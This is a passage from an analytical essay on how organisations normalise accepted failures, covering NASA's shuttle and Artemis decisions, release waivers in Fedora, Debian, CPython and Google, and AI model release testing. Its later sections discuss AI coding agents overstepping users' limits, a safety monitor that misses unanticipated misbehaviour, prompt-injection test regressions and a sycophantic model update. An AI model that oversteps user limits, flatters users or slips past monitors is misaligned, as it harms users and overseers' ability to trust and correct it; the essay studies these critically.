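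NASA's standard for responding to debris strikes had slipped between 1988 and 2003. When debris hit the shuttle Atlantis in December 1988, Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage the day after launch with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm. Columbia carried no arm in 2003, so engineers tried to get pictures from the Defense Department. Managers cancelled the first request and asked the engineers to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for images, without telling them how. Managers also accepted a damage estimate from a model used outside its validated limits by a factor of 400.

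Columbia is usually presented as confirmation of Vaughan's theory, and it does partly support it. After Challenger, NASA transferred or retired the managers responsible and opened the higher reviews to engineers, yet a similar history developed under different people, which is hard to blame on a few bad managers. But the Columbia board's report isn't independent of Vaughan's work. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she joined the board's research staff and worked on the chapters about organisational causes, so it is unsurprising that they use her categories. Those chapters also make the two histories look more alike than they were. The board writes that NASA demoted the booster joint from Criticality 1 to 1R before Challenger, but in the Rogers Commission's account the only change was from 1R to 1.

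### What the theory has trouble with

Vaughan examined the three most controversial rule violations alleged by the Rogers Commission and concluded that all three actions followed NASA's rules. In her view, some commissioners had misunderstood the word "waiver", taking it to mean casually dismissing a requirement when it was a formal procedure. This is good evidence against misconduct as a general explanation, but three cases can't show that NASA always followed its rules. Marshall's failure to report the launch constraint did break them. In 2003, too, the board found that managers had acted outside the rules while holding their engineers to strict protocol.

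A defender can answer that the theory requires people only to believe they were within the rules. Mulloy's testimony fits this, since he described the launch constraint as much looser than its written definition. But then almost any breach can count as normalization. The theory is testable only if something would count against it, such as a manager who thought the joint was unsafe and launched anyway, or who knew he was hiding something his superiors were entitled to hear. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, later said that some people at NASA and Thiokol were untruthful in the days and months after the accident, but that is better evidence of how they protected themselves than of why they had launched. On the evidence, normalization explains fairly well why managers thought the joint was safe, but much less well why they failed to report the constraint.

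Not everyone came to see the damage as normal. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board acknowledges disagreement among engineers only in the months just before Challenger, but Keith Coates and George Morefield had already voiced doubts in 1984. These engineers are counterexamples if normalization means that a whole group loses its sense of danger. The theory works better as an account of the official assessment. Once a readiness review had declared a fault acceptable, that finding determined how much money and testing the fault received, and anyone who disagreed had to prove that flying was unsafe. Roger Boisjoly could not quantify the effect of cold because nobody had paid for the tests. In 2003, engineers could not prove that Columbia's wing was damaged without the pictures their managers had refused them. The theory fits Columbia better than Challenger, because the board found no written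 record of growing alarm about the foam like the one Thiokol's engineers left about the O-rings.

Pressure from schedule and budget is a simpler explanation. NASA's managers wanted to launch, so they preferred to call a fault harmless if it would be expensive to investigate. The board itself judged schedule and budget "equally influential" with the official definition of risk. In late 2002 managers were working towards a fixed date in February 2004 for launching Node 2, a part of the space station, and a long investigation of the foam would have put that date at risk.

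Pressure alone can't explain this, though, because NASA did stop for other faults, sometimes for months. Cracked metal balls in a propellant-line support could clearly lead to the loss of the vehicle, so managers accepted the delay. Pressure seems to have determined how managers handled ambiguous faults, which seem to have looked ambiguous because managers had accepted them before. The delays for the serious faults then used up the slack in the schedule, which left even less time for the foam. Vaughan reasonably includes all this in her theory, under the culture of production, but that makes it impossible to tell from two accidents at one agency how much each part contributed. A comparison with an organisation that had similar anomalies and no deadline would help, but neither Vaughan nor the board offers one.

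I would not say that any of these three problems is fatal.

A more serious weakness is that investigators choose cases that ended badly. The board cites Barry Turner, who studied 85 accidents and disasters and found that each had a long incubation period in which people ignored or misread warning signs. But the shuttle had anomalies on every mission and flew with hundreds of waivers, and most of what NASA accepted never hurt anybody. If the same gradual acceptance also came before thousands of harmless outcomes, finding it before an accident is little evidence of how dangerous it is.

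Vaughan recognises the problem of hindsight. She points out that after Columbia, people focused on what had failed and overlooked the mistakes that NASA's earlier reforms had prevented. She also presents the theory as an explanation of how organisations slide, which does not commit her to predicting that every slide ends in disaster. To make a forecast, someone would have to list every anomaly that an organisation had accepted by a certain date and follow each one. After Columbia, NASA's new Engineering and Safety Center planned something similar. It would re-examine anomalies that engineers had called harmless, using a common database that went back to the start of the shuttle program. A count of how many of those judgements were wrong would be more useful than another accident history.

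### Two teams, one series of anomalies

The process Vaughan describes looks a lot like learning. Engineers always find that a machine behaves differently from the drawings, and they would never finish anything if they stopped for every difference.

Suppose two teams test the same rocket motor, which has a protective liner 10 millimetres thick. The specification allows no wear. In firings of 70, 80, 90 and 100 seconds, both teams find 1, 2, 3 and 4 millimetres of wear respectively. Each time, they accept the result and continue testing.

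The first team accepted the wear because it was only slightly worse than before and the motor survived. The second team worked out after two firings that the liner starts to burn at 60 seconds and then loses a tenth of a millimetre per second. It used this to predict 3 and 4 millimetres of wear before the third and fourth firings. Both teams have drifted equally far from the specification, and their lists of accepted anomalies would look the same.

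The next firing will last 75 seconds, so the second team expects 1.5 millimetres of wear. If it finds 5, its explanation is wrong and it has to stop, because it can no longer predict the wear. The first team could accept 5 millimetres as one more small step. If it found 1.5, it might conclude that the problem was going away, which is how a mixed signal misleads people. The second team also knows to refuse a 160-second firing, because it calculates that no liner would be left by then. The first team's only reason to refuse would be that it had never tried a firing that long.

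A team is learning rather than drifting if it has a causal explanation that predicts the next result and is prepared to give that explanation up if results contradict it. Thiokol met the first condition with a physical model that predicted the damage, but when flight 51-B contradicted the model, Thiokol and NASA explained the result away and kept relying on a similar analysis for the field joint.

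NASA did not get even that far with the foam. Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings* includes the finding that NASA did not fully understand why foam came off on almost every flight. Engineers had made small vent holes in the foam because they thought trapped gas was pushing pieces off, but the board's experiments indicated that other mechanisms might be at work.

A model can predict well and still not cover the important question. The second team knows how fast the liner wears but may not know whether a worn liner can suddenly tear.

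### Artemis II

That question came up again when NASA sent four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026. On the earlier, uncrewed Artemis I flight, the Orion capsule's heat shield had lost charred material in 103 places. The NASA Office of Inspector General (2024) warned that this and other anomalies posed "significant risks to the safety of the crew", but NASA flew Artemis II with the same kind of shield. Both shuttle histories began the same way, with a part that failed to perform as designed, a safe return, and another flight without replacing the part.

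But NASA had looked for the cause first. Artemis I had used a *skip entry*, in which the capsule dips into the atmosphere, rises out and re-enters. Between the dips, the outside of the heat shield heated more slowly, but gas kept forming inside the shield's outer material, Avcoat. Most of the Avcoat was not permeable enough to let the gas out, so pressure built up and cracked it. Preflight tests had not revealed this problem because they used much higher heating rates, at which the charred Avcoat becomes permeable and lets the gas escape.

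Engineers reproduced the cracking in a test chamber and ran 121 tests in all. They also found that the patches of Avcoat that were permeable before the flight had not cracked, as the explanation implied. An independent review under Paul Hill, a former shuttle flight director, agreed with NASA about the cause. NASA then kept the shield and changed the flight path so that the capsule would spend less time at the temperatures that had caused the cracking.

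Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield researcher, called the plan "crazy" in a story carried by KEYT. According to TechSpot, he objected that NASA's computer model could show when a crack would start but not map the stresses that make it grow. Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, also had doubts, but lost them when he saw how closely the model matched the damage on Artemis I. Engineers had tuned the model to the Artemis I data, however, which makes the match weaker evidence. In January 2026 Hill's team and NASA engineers met two concerned former astronauts, who afterwards appeared to accept the decision, according to The Planetary Society's *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?*. Camarda continued to oppose it, Zimmerman reports in *Former astronaut once again blasts NASA decision to fly Artemis-2 manned*.

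Before the capsule returned, Orion's program manager, Howard Hu, told National Geographic, in *Artemis II's last test*, that he expected the heat shield to lose some char, but less than on Artemis I. NASA has since counted nine spots of char loss, against 103 on the earlier flight, and says the shield performed in line with its predictions. This is a success for the explanation, because another hundred spots would have refuted it. But the test was not very demanding, since Hu gave no number and 40 spots would also have fitted his prediction.

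The result also does little to resolve Camarda's objection about crack growth. According to Live Science's *Artemis II heat shield aced its blistering reentry, ghostly underwater photo reveals*, he had accused NASA of "playing Russian roulette" with the crew. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, had made the same comparison about the shuttle. The Columbia board rejected it because a player knows that death may be imminent, whereas NASA's managers had not seen the danger. Camarda was disputing the size of a risk that NASA had openly acknowledged, and one safe return can't show how large that risk was.

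On the whole, Artemis II looks more like the second team than the first. NASA had a cause it could reproduce, changed the conditions accordingly and said beforehand what it expected to see. It also limited the exception by making the Avcoat in the next shield consistently permeable. But Artemis III will stay in low Earth orbit, so no crew will return from the Moon behind the new shield until Artemis IV, which NASA plans for 2028.

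## Waivers in software release practice

NASA's exception for Artemis II would end with that mission because the next heat shield would use a different version of Avcoat. Software projects also release products that miss a release criterion. Several make these exceptions publicly, so anyone can check whether they end.

### What a sound waiver contains

In the invented chat company, the vice-president's note recorded only the 6% failure rate and a promised fix. A sound waiver would have more in it:

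- The criterion missed: no more than 25 failures on the 500 sycophancy prompts.
- The evidence: 30 failures, with the answers attached, and 31 on a fresh set of 500.
- The reason this release is safe enough: the current model gives dangerous advice on drug doses, the candidate does not, and none of its failures concerned health.
- A limit that voids the waiver: more than 35 failures on any later set of 500, or one case of the model endorsing a user's plan to stop taking a medicine.
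- An owner: the engineer, by name, who has to deliver the fix.
- An expiry date: 30 days after release.

The expiry date of a 30-day waiver only matters if missing it has a consequence. The company could say that it will release no other update until the fix is in. That would be more credible than threatening to go back to the old model. Everyone would know that threat was empty, because the old model gives the dangerous advice on doses.

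A one-off waiver covers a single release and then lapses. If someone grants it again for the next release, it is a renewed waiver. A standing exemption has no end date and may cover a whole class of failures in advance. NASA's 1983 waiver for the booster joint was a standing exemption, while Mulloy renewed his waiver of the 1985 launch constraint for each flight.

A renewed waiver has become a new rule if the release would go ahead without it, or if the only reason for renewing it is that the last version went out the same way. The company is then working to a limit of 6%, and it should say so and defend the change as a redefinition. If the release would stop without the renewal, the old criterion still has force. Counting renewals is a cruder test, because a second renewal can be sound if the fix is half finished and fresh tests look good.

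### Fedora

Fedora, a free operating system based on Linux, has written criteria for the beta and final versions of each release. A bug that violates them is a *blocker*. Users and developers can propose blockers, and the quality assurance, development and release engineering groups accept or reject the proposals, mostly at weekly public meetings. They explain each decision in the bug report and link to the minutes. Rejected bugs keep a label, so anyone who proposes one again can see that the groups have already considered it.

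At the go/no-go meeting that follows, quality assurance approves the release only if testers have completed the validation tests and no accepted blocker remains unaddressed. Fedora allows "no room for discretion in this determination", and a release that misses the criteria slips by a week. But the same meeting can also serve as a blocker review, where the groups have plenty of discretion to decide whether a bug is a blocker. If they decide it isn't, the bug doesn't hold up the release.

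Fedora's policy lets reviewers waive a blocker bug if someone proposed it as a blocker five days or fewer before the scheduled go/no-go meeting, or if developers can't practically fix it in a reasonable time. The groups reviewing the bug must agree that it violates the release criteria before they discuss waiving it. This order makes it harder to claim afterwards that the bug was never a blocker. The groups can consider how severe and visible the bug is, how many users are likely to encounter it, and whether someone could have proposed it earlier. A waived bug almost always becomes a blocker for a specific later milestone, usually the next one.

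The policy has no rule that voids a waiver, even when the reason for it no longer applies. Suppose the groups waive a late bug because fixing it would take a week, and then another bug delays the release by a week anyway. The first bug would still be waived. Ben Cotton, a program manager for Fedora, proposed that a bug should lose its last-minute status whenever the meeting decides against release. The published policy does not include his wording.

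Fedora has also had a standing exemption for laptops that fail to sleep or wake properly. The project concedes that in theory such bugs should block a release, because laptop users need the function. But this part of the kernel is so tricky that Fedora "could never commit to a release date" if they did. By contrast, reusing the default wallpaper of either of the last two releases is an automatic blocker, which a member of any of the three groups can accept without formal review. Anyone can check a wallpaper and replace it quickly, so the contrast suggests that what blocks a Fedora release depends partly on what is easy to fix.

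### Debian

Debian, another free operating system, can often avoid a waiver by leaving the faulty software out. In 1999, Anthony Towns defined a release-critical bug as one that would keep its package out of the release if nobody fixed it. The project would delay the release only if it couldn't reasonably remove the package. Debian later automated many of these removals but exempts *key packages*, which it can't easily do without. According to *Buster is headed for a long hard freeze*, a post about the 2019 release, more than half of the release-critical bugs were in key packages.

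A release manager can exempt such a bug by tagging it. Debian's *Information regarding the bug processing system for package maintainers and bug triagers* lists thirteen of these tags, one for each release from *sarge-ignore* to *duke-ignore*. The tag *trixie-ignore* exempts a bug only for the trixie release. When work moves on to the next release, forky, the bug blocks again unless a release manager authorises *forky-ignore*. Each exemption therefore expires with the release named in its tag, and renewing it adds a second tag to the same bug.

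The tag does not contain a reason. Debian's *Release Critical Issues for trixie* requires explicit authorisation from a release manager but no written justification. In 2008, a contributor complained in a message carried by the Linux news site LWN that at least six bugs had the tag *lenny-ignore* "without explanation". All six concerned breaches of Debian's free software guidelines, and the contributor thought each report should at least contain a meaningful justification. A request for a tag can have its own bug report, which could include the justification. Debian (2025) lists a closed request to exempt a build failure in the package scilab from blocking trixie.

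The argument over Debian's lenny release ended in a vote of the project's developers. Debian had promised a completely free operating system, but its kernel packages contained firmware that many developers considered non-free. One option in the *General Resolution* was to delay lenny, on the grounds that the project had known about non-free parts "for two previous releases". Around that time, 31 bugs had the *lenny-ignore* tag, which meant they would not block the release. Supporters of the delay wanted the project to stop making such exceptions.

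The winning option was called "Assume blobs comply with GPL unless proven otherwise" (a blob is firmware without readable source code, and the GPL is the kernel's licence). Bdale Garbee, who announced the result, took it to mean that lenny could go ahead with the kernel packages it had. Debian had made the change openly and by vote, but the exemption was now close to a rule, because anyone who wanted to stop the release over a blob's licence had to prove the violation.

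The tags also affect what people mean by "zero bugs". In April 2019 Debian's release team counted 150 release-critical bugs in buster and wrote that the number had to reach zero. When a reader asked for a list, the contributor wRAR (2019) replied in *Re: Bits from the Release Team* with a search that leaves out bugs tagged *buster-ignore*. In that search, tagging a bug lowers the total just as fixing it does. Two years later, Hideki Yamane (2021) reported in *Q: Number of RC bugs* that the total for the next release was 262, 119 or 59, depending on the web page and the filter.

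### CPython

Whether a bug blocks a release of CPython, the standard version of the Python programming language, is mostly up to one release manager. Volunteers who sort bug reports can label a bug *release-blocker* or *deferred-blocker*, and under Python's *GitHub labels* the release manager then decides whether the label is justified.

*PEP 101*, Python's release manual (Warsaw and van Rossum, 2001), forbids any release while a release-blocker is open. A deferred-blocker allows the current release but holds up a later one. No release candidate or final version may go out with either kind open. But the release manager can release an early test version by relabelling its release-blockers, or as the manual puts it, "bump them down to deferred". This is sensible for an alpha, which nobody expects to be finished.

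In March 2022 a developer asked what would stop people from deferring a bug past the beta or even the final release. The release manager, pablogsal (2022), quoted the developers' guide, under which a deferred bug becomes a release-blocker for the following release. He added that he normally promoted the bugs by hand and that all of them became full blockers in the beta. At least in his practice, then, these waivers expired only if someone remembered to change the label.

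The final release of Python 3.14.0 went out on 7 October 2025 with four such bugs unresolved. *Releasing Python 3.14.0* (hugovk, 2025), the release manager's blog post about the day, reports that a new release-blocker had appeared the day before, "but it can wait until 3.14.1", and that three deferred-blockers were also waiting for 3.14.1. On a strict reading of the manual, any one of the four should have stopped the release. Going ahead could easily have been the right decision, since a bug-fix version was due to follow and a delay would have held up everyone who was waiting for 3.14. But a waiver is supposed to justify the conclusion that the bugs could wait, and the post gives no reasons for it, though the bug reports may.

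### Google's error budget

Google's reliability engineers use an *error budget* to tolerate failures without debating each one. *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* defines this budget as 1 minus the service's reliability target. A 99.9% availability target allows the service to be unavailable for 0.1% of the time, which is 43.2 of the 43,200 minutes in a 30-day month, the figure in Google's *Availability Table*. Two 20-minute outages leave 3.2 minutes, and another of five minutes exceeds the budget. Developers may launch new features, within reason, as long as some budget remains. Once they have used it up, releases stop until the service has regained enough budget or the month resets.

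Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that the company usually counts failed requests instead of minutes of downtime because time-based availability means little for services spread around the world. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes a game service that receives a million requests in four weeks and may fail on 1,000 of them.

If the game service exceeds its error budget, the team halts all changes except security fixes and fixes for the most urgent class of bug. The chief technology officer settles disputes about the calculation. The team doesn't have to switch from new features to reliability work if the cause was, for example, a company-wide network fault, or if errors counted against the budget only because someone had misclassified them. But the team must work on reliability if someone misclassified errors that would have put the service over budget and so left them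 out of the count. The reviewers in the invented chat company had no rule for such omissions.

Google's engineers don't always stop releases when a service has used up its error budget. *Applying the Escalation Policy* (Tipton and Bramley, 2018) describes a scenario in which half of all requests fail for an hour, which uses about 70% of a 30-day budget, and everyday errors take the service over the limit. Releases continue if the engineers know the cause and judge it rare or adequately mitigated. In another scenario, errors rise to 0.15% and nobody can find out why. The service exceeds its 30-day budget after 20 days, and releases stop. The policy deliberately favours speed of development and blocks releases only if the budget is gone and the cause is still unknown.

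A company may also refuse to postpone a launch, for instance because of a conference. For such cases, Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018), in *Good housekeeping for error budgets*, suggest a *silver bullet*, a very limited right for product managers to override a freeze and release a critical feature. Using one counts as a failure, and the team has to investigate why it was needed. Hilton, Warner and Bramley also warn that if developers keep writing features during a freeze, the backlog goes out all at once afterwards and things break.

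### A budget or case-by-case approval

When a manager approves exceptions one at a time, the tenth request can look as reasonable as the first. A budget makes the tenth harder to get because the first nine have used up most of it. But if the budget resets each calendar month, a team that exceeds it on the 28th may not have to stop at all, so Hilton and colleagues prefer a rolling window.

An error budget suits outages because minutes of downtime can be added together, but waived bugs vary too much in severity to be counted this way. If a project allowed itself four waivers a year, a reused wallpaper would count as much as a bug that erases disks. An error budget also counts harm only after users have suffered it, which is tolerable for a failed page load but much less so for bad medical advice. Finally, teams are expected to use up their error budget, and a product team shouldn't treat dangerous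 answers as an allowance.

The silver bullet looks like the better kind of waiver for criteria that concern serious harm, because someone still has to argue for the particular release and the number of exceptions is limited.

### Do waivers make the next one easier?

The main argument for waivers is that when a gate doesn't allow them, people are tempted to write criteria they already know they can meet. Fedora came close to this with bugs in laptop sleep. The project couldn't both enforce the criterion and keep its release dates, so it stopped treating those bugs as blockers. Waiving them release by release would have been more trouble, but it would have brought the problem to the three groups' attention each time.

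People may also bypass a gate that has no official waiver process. Fedora contributors sometimes let late blocker bugs pass before they had a written policy for doing so. When they discussed such a policy in 2019, one contributor expected it to lead to more waived bugs but supported it anyway, because the informal waivers felt like cheating.

That prediction is also the argument against waivers. Vaughan found that the first acceptance of a burned O-ring served as a precedent for later ones, and Fedora's list of factors could allow something similar. One factor is whether the current stable release already has the bug. This is reasonable, since delaying the new version doesn't help people who already have the bug, but it can also make a bug that was released once easier to accept at the next review. Another factor is the total delay so far, so a bug found after three postponements may be accepted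 even though the same bug would have blocked the release if found before the first.

The case for allowing some waivers seems stronger, provided each one states its reason and lapses unless someone argues for it again. These projects' rules don't show whether waivers multiply even then, but Debian's bug reports might. For each release since sarge, someone could count the bugs with an *ignore* tag and work out what share already had one from the previous release. If that share rose from release to release, it would be good evidence that one waiver makes the next easier.

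## Failures judged acceptable

A waiver should include the reason the release is safe enough despite the failure. That reason is nearly always one of five: the result is noise, the test is faulty, the harm is minor, another safeguard covers it, or gains elsewhere outweigh it. People also use these arguments to avoid needing a waiver, by concluding that nothing really failed. Any of the five can be right, but each needs a different kind of evidence.

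### The safety factor of three

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the Rogers Commission's report, Feynman traces the threefold margin that Thiokol's managers claimed on the night before Challenger's launch to two findings about O-rings. On flight 51-C, hot gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep. Officials called the difference "a safety factor of three".

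Engineers normally use a safety factor to allow for loads and flaws they can't foresee, for example by designing a bridge to bear three times its expected load. If a beam then cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, Feynman wrote, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. Erosion likewise meant that the O-ring had no safety factor, because it was not designed to erode.

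The factor of three would have been a safety margin if NASA had known that the next burn could not be three times as deep. Thiokol had a model to predict the depth. Feynman accepted its calculation of the heat as reasonable physics, but its calculation of lost rubber from that heat relied on curve fitting. The model assumed that erosion varied with the 0.58 power of the heat, an exponent chosen to best fit data on a similar material. Some of those data points lay a factor of two above or below the curve, so a burn twice as deep as predicted would have been unsurprising, even without the uncertainty about the strength of the gas jet. Gas had also blown past rings that had lost little or no rubber, and a margin in burn depth did not protect against that.

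A damaged part can still have a usable safety margin. According to Feynman, the Federal Aviation Administration counted any crack in a turbine blade as a failure but was considering rules that would account for how long a crack takes to grow into a fracture. It would have allowed for that time only after careful analysis with known models, within a known range of experience and with thoroughly tested materials.

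The same standard applies to other products. Suppose an employee at the invented chat company notes that users start complaining about flattery only when a model fails on 18% of the sycophancy prompts, and concludes that the candidate, at 6%, has a safety factor of three. The company had not planned for 6%, and until someone knows why the rate rose, nobody can say how much higher it is in long conversations that the prompts don't cover.

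### Noise

The hypothetical candidate model failed on 30 of 500 prompts, and the current model failed on 20. An engineer could object that chance alone often produces a gap of ten failures.

The usual check is to divide the difference by its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between two samples this large. If both models really failed on 5% of prompts, the standard error would be the square root of 0.05 × 0.95 × (1/500 + 1/500), or about 1.38 percentage points. Dividing the observed difference of 2 points by this gives a z of about 1.45. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if z is beyond 1.96 in either direction, which chance alone would produce about 5% of the time. The engineer is therefore right that the rise from 4% to 6% is "not significant".

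The candidate could still be worse. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, runs from 0.7 points better to 4.7 points worse. If the true rates are 4% and 6%, a test with 500 prompts per model finds a significant difference only about 31% of the time. To reach the usual target of 80%, the company would need about 1,860 prompts per model. A team that tests on 500 and releases whenever the difference isn't significant will let through about seven in ten updates that are this much worse, and more if it uses fewer prompts.

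Robert Lund complained that Thiokol had to prove it wasn't ready to launch. A significance test puts anyone who doubts the candidate in the same position. A *non-inferiority test* reverses the burden of proof. The company decides beforehand how much worse an update may be, say 2 points, and assumes that the candidate is at least that much worse until the data rule it out. The candidate passes only if the upper end of the confidence interval for the drop is below 2 points. Here it is 4.7, so the candidate fails.

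With 500 prompts, even a candidate that failed on exactly 20 would not pass this test, because its interval would reach 2.4 points. If the candidate is truly no worse, the company needs about 1,500 prompts per model for an 80% chance of showing it. Prompts cost little to run, but good ones take time to write.

The calculation so far also treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, although both models answered the same 500 prompts. A *paired* test considers only the prompts on which one model failed and the other passed. Suppose both models failed on the same 15 prompts. Then the current model failed alone on 5 and the candidate failed alone on 15. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time, so the difference is significant. If the models had no failures in common, the split would be 20 to 30, and one at least that uneven would occur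 by chance about 20% of the time. The same totals can therefore be significant or not, depending on how many failures the models share, and an engineer who calls a result noise should say which test they used.

The simplest remedy is to test again. In the sound waiver described earlier, the candidate failed on 31 of a fresh set of 500 prompts. If the current model failed on 20 of the same 500, the combined totals would be 61 and 40 failures in 1,000 prompts. Even without pairing the results by prompt, z would be about 2.1, and the waiver would need a different justification.

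Noise also affects results under the fixed limit of 25 failures, and it can make a candidate pass wrongly as well as fail wrongly. A candidate with a true failure rate of 6% would pass about one time in five. A team that blames noise only when a candidate fails is in effect using a looser limit than 5%.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) uses a paired test to compare the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, on deliberately difficult prompts. The scores are the share of answers that do not break OpenAI's policies. Two categories fell significantly, and OpenAI called the models "comparable" on all the others, including hate, which fell from 0.904 to 0.827, and extremism, which fell from 1.000 to 0.943. The table does not give the number of prompts, but the extremism scores of recent Instant models (1.000, 0.981 and 0.943) match 0, 1 and 3 failures in 53 prompts. If the set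 is that small, OpenAI would still have called the two models comparable on extremism if the new one had failed on five prompts and its predecessor on none.

OpenAI does have some evidence that drops in these scores can be unreliable. In March, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reported a drop in the graphic violence score, from 0.852 for GPT-5.2 Instant to 0.781 for GPT-5.3 Instant, which OpenAI said had low statistical significance. In the May card, which lists the category as "gore", the same two models scored 0.766 and 0.867, so the newer one was ahead. Chance may not be the only reason for the reversal, since OpenAI compares the latest version of each model and some other scores also moved a lot. Still, a drop that reverses when measured again is a poor reason to block a release. The drop in sexual content did not reverse, going from 0.926 to 0.866 in March and from 0.940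 to 0.857 in May.

### Flaky tests

Programmers call a test *flaky* if it both passes and fails on the same version of the code. Flaky tests waste hours on false alarms, so programmers have good reason to be impatient with them. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2023) measured what a project would lose by ignoring them.

Haben and colleagues collected test results from 10,000 consecutive builds (assembled versions) of the Chromium web browser between March and December 2022. When a test fails, Chromium's system reruns it up to five times. If the test passes on any rerun, the system labels it flaky and lets the build through. If the test fails every time, the system blocks the build, and the researchers counted the test as having found a real fault.

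They then trained a classifier on the first 8,000 builds to recognise flaky tests by the words in their code, and tested it on the failures in the last 2,000. When the classifier labelled a failure flaky, it was right 99.2% of the time. But it also labelled 76.2% of the failures caused by real faults as flaky (1,768 of 2,320). These errors barely affected the first figure because flaky failures outnumbered real ones by more than 90 to one, so labelling every failure flaky would have been right 98.9% of the time.

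A test with a history of flakiness can still catch a real fault. Of the 2,343 tests that found a fault at some point, 897 were flaky in other builds. In 1,766 of the 2,415 builds with a real fault, or nearly three-quarters, every test that caught the fault had a history of flakiness, so a developer who ignored such tests would have missed it. Haben and colleagues acknowledge that some of these "real" faults may have been flaky failures that five reruns did not expose. Other projects may also differ from Chromium.

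*The impact of failing, flaky, and high failure tests* reports a similar pattern in the Firefox browser. Builds that passed every test had a median of two crash reports from users. Builds with flaky tests had a median of 514 in beta versions and 234 in production versions, about as many as builds with failing tests in general. This association doesn't show that decisions to ignore tests led to the crashes. A large, hurried change could cause both the test problems and the crashes.

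Calling a failure flaky is sound if somebody has rerun the failure on the same code and found why the result varies. A test's history is much weaker evidence. Haben and colleagues cite a project at Apple that cut flakiness by 44% while losing less than 1% of fault detection. But a test that passes on the second try may still have exposed a real fault in the product. A Chromium printing test timed out and then passed, and developers traced the problem to a huge memory allocation that intermittently crashed the browser's graphics process.

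This matters more for a chat model, because the model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If it encourages a dangerous plan in one run out of five, the four good answers don't make the bad one a testing error, because about one in five users who ask that question will get the dangerous answer.

### A faulty test

A claim that the test is wrong is easier to check than most if the fault can be described without mentioning the candidate. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the score for hate fell from 0.943 for GPT-5.4 Thinking to 0.868 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI found that the drop came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and such requests do not break its policies.

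That reason is specific, and anyone with the prompts could confirm it. To show whether it explains the lower score, OpenAI would have to remove those requests, score both models again and publish the result. Both models need rescoring because GPT-5.4 Thinking may have lost points on the same requests. Twelve days later, GPT-5.5 Instant also scored lower on hate, a category that now included harassment. This time OpenAI argued that the drop was not statistically significant and did not say whether translations had contributed to it.

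A team that attributes a regression to a grader's false positives has to show that the new model triggers them more often than the old one, for instance because it quotes the offensive text it is criticising. If the grader wrongly fails 3% of any model's answers, the error cancels out in the comparison.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the model did 1.17 percentage points worse than its predecessor on an automated test of text safety. It also refused acceptable requests more often, by 0.84 points, so the company had not simply traded some caution for helpfulness. Google DeepMind's reviewers read the flagged answers and concluded that the losses were "overwhelmingly either a) false positives or b) not egregious". Because the company gives no breakdown, readers cannot tell whether most were false positives, which would mean the test needs repair, or mild violations,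 which would mean the model got worse. The same sentence appears in the earlier *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*. The company's better evidence is that specialist testers from outside the development team found content safety similar to that of the previous model or improved.

Even if a test is too easy, that doesn't excuse failing it. On OpenAI's prompt injection test, the score fell from 99.8% for GPT-5.4 Thinking to 96.3% for GPT-5.5, so the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi thought 99.8% was far too high for a realistic test, but still took the drop as a sign that GPT-5.5 was similar or modestly worse in practice. OpenAI gave no reason in the card for accepting the drop.

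### Minor harm

To argue that a failure is minor, a developer needs a severity scale that existed before the failure and a grader that applies it to both the old and new versions. OpenAI had both when it assessed GPT-5.5 as a coding agent. It replayed parts of internal coding sessions with simulated tools, had each model produce the next turn, and used an automated monitor to grade misaligned actions (those the user didn't want) from 0 to 4. GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 Thinking in several categories. For example, it more often ignored users' limits on code changes, and more often took action when the user had only asked a question.

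Nearly all of this was low severity. Grade 3 made up 0.01% for both models, and grade 4 never occurred. OpenAI also tested the monitor, which caught 97.6% of grade 3 cases in repeated runs on 21 real transcripts. These results are good evidence that the increase was minor, at least for the kinds of misbehaviour the monitor was designed to detect.

The evidence is weaker for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. To simulate misbehaviour nobody had anticipated, OpenAI removed each category in turn from the monitor's instructions. The monitor then gave a grade of 3 to fewer than half of the cases that deserved it, though 95% still got at least a 2. OpenAI's human reviewers mainly look at grades 3 and 4, so they could miss a new and serious problem that the monitor graded as minor. OpenAI says it is developing ways to send unusual cases with lower grades for human review.

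### Another safeguard

GPT-5.5 Instant's scores dropped significantly in two categories, gore (from 0.867 to 0.703) and sexual content (from 0.857 to 0.806). The share of bad answers on gore more than doubled, from 13% to 30%, though the prompts were much harder than normal traffic. For sexual content, OpenAI pointed to an additional safeguard intended to keep graphic erotic material from reaching users. It also restricts both kinds of content for users it believes may be under 18, but it named no extra safeguard against gore for adults.

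OpenAI runs these tests without system-level safeguards "to ensure the model's underlying behavior meets our safety bar". A second safeguard is a good reason to tolerate some failures in the first, but even if system-level safeguards protect users well, they don't show whether the model itself meets that bar.

How well the filter protects users depends on which failures it catches. If it stops 90% of the sexual content that the old model wrongly produced, the old model's failure rate of 14.3% on the test becomes 1.4% for users. If it also stops 90% of the new model's failures, the new model's rate for users is 1.9%, and the regression hardly matters. But if the additional failures are ones the filter doesn't recognise, the full increase of 5.1 points reaches users, and the rate is 6.5%. The shuttle's secondary O-ring had this weakness, because joint rotation loosened both rings.

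The company can find out by running the failed prompts through the complete product and counting the outputs that get through. It should do this for every way people can access the model, since a filter in ChatGPT may not protect customers of other developers' products built on the same model. OpenAI publishes no such count for sexual content in either Instant card.

### Gains elsewhere, and GPT‑4o in April 2025

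OpenAI decided to release the sycophantic GPT‑4o update because of its gains, and has published an unusually frank account of the decision. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

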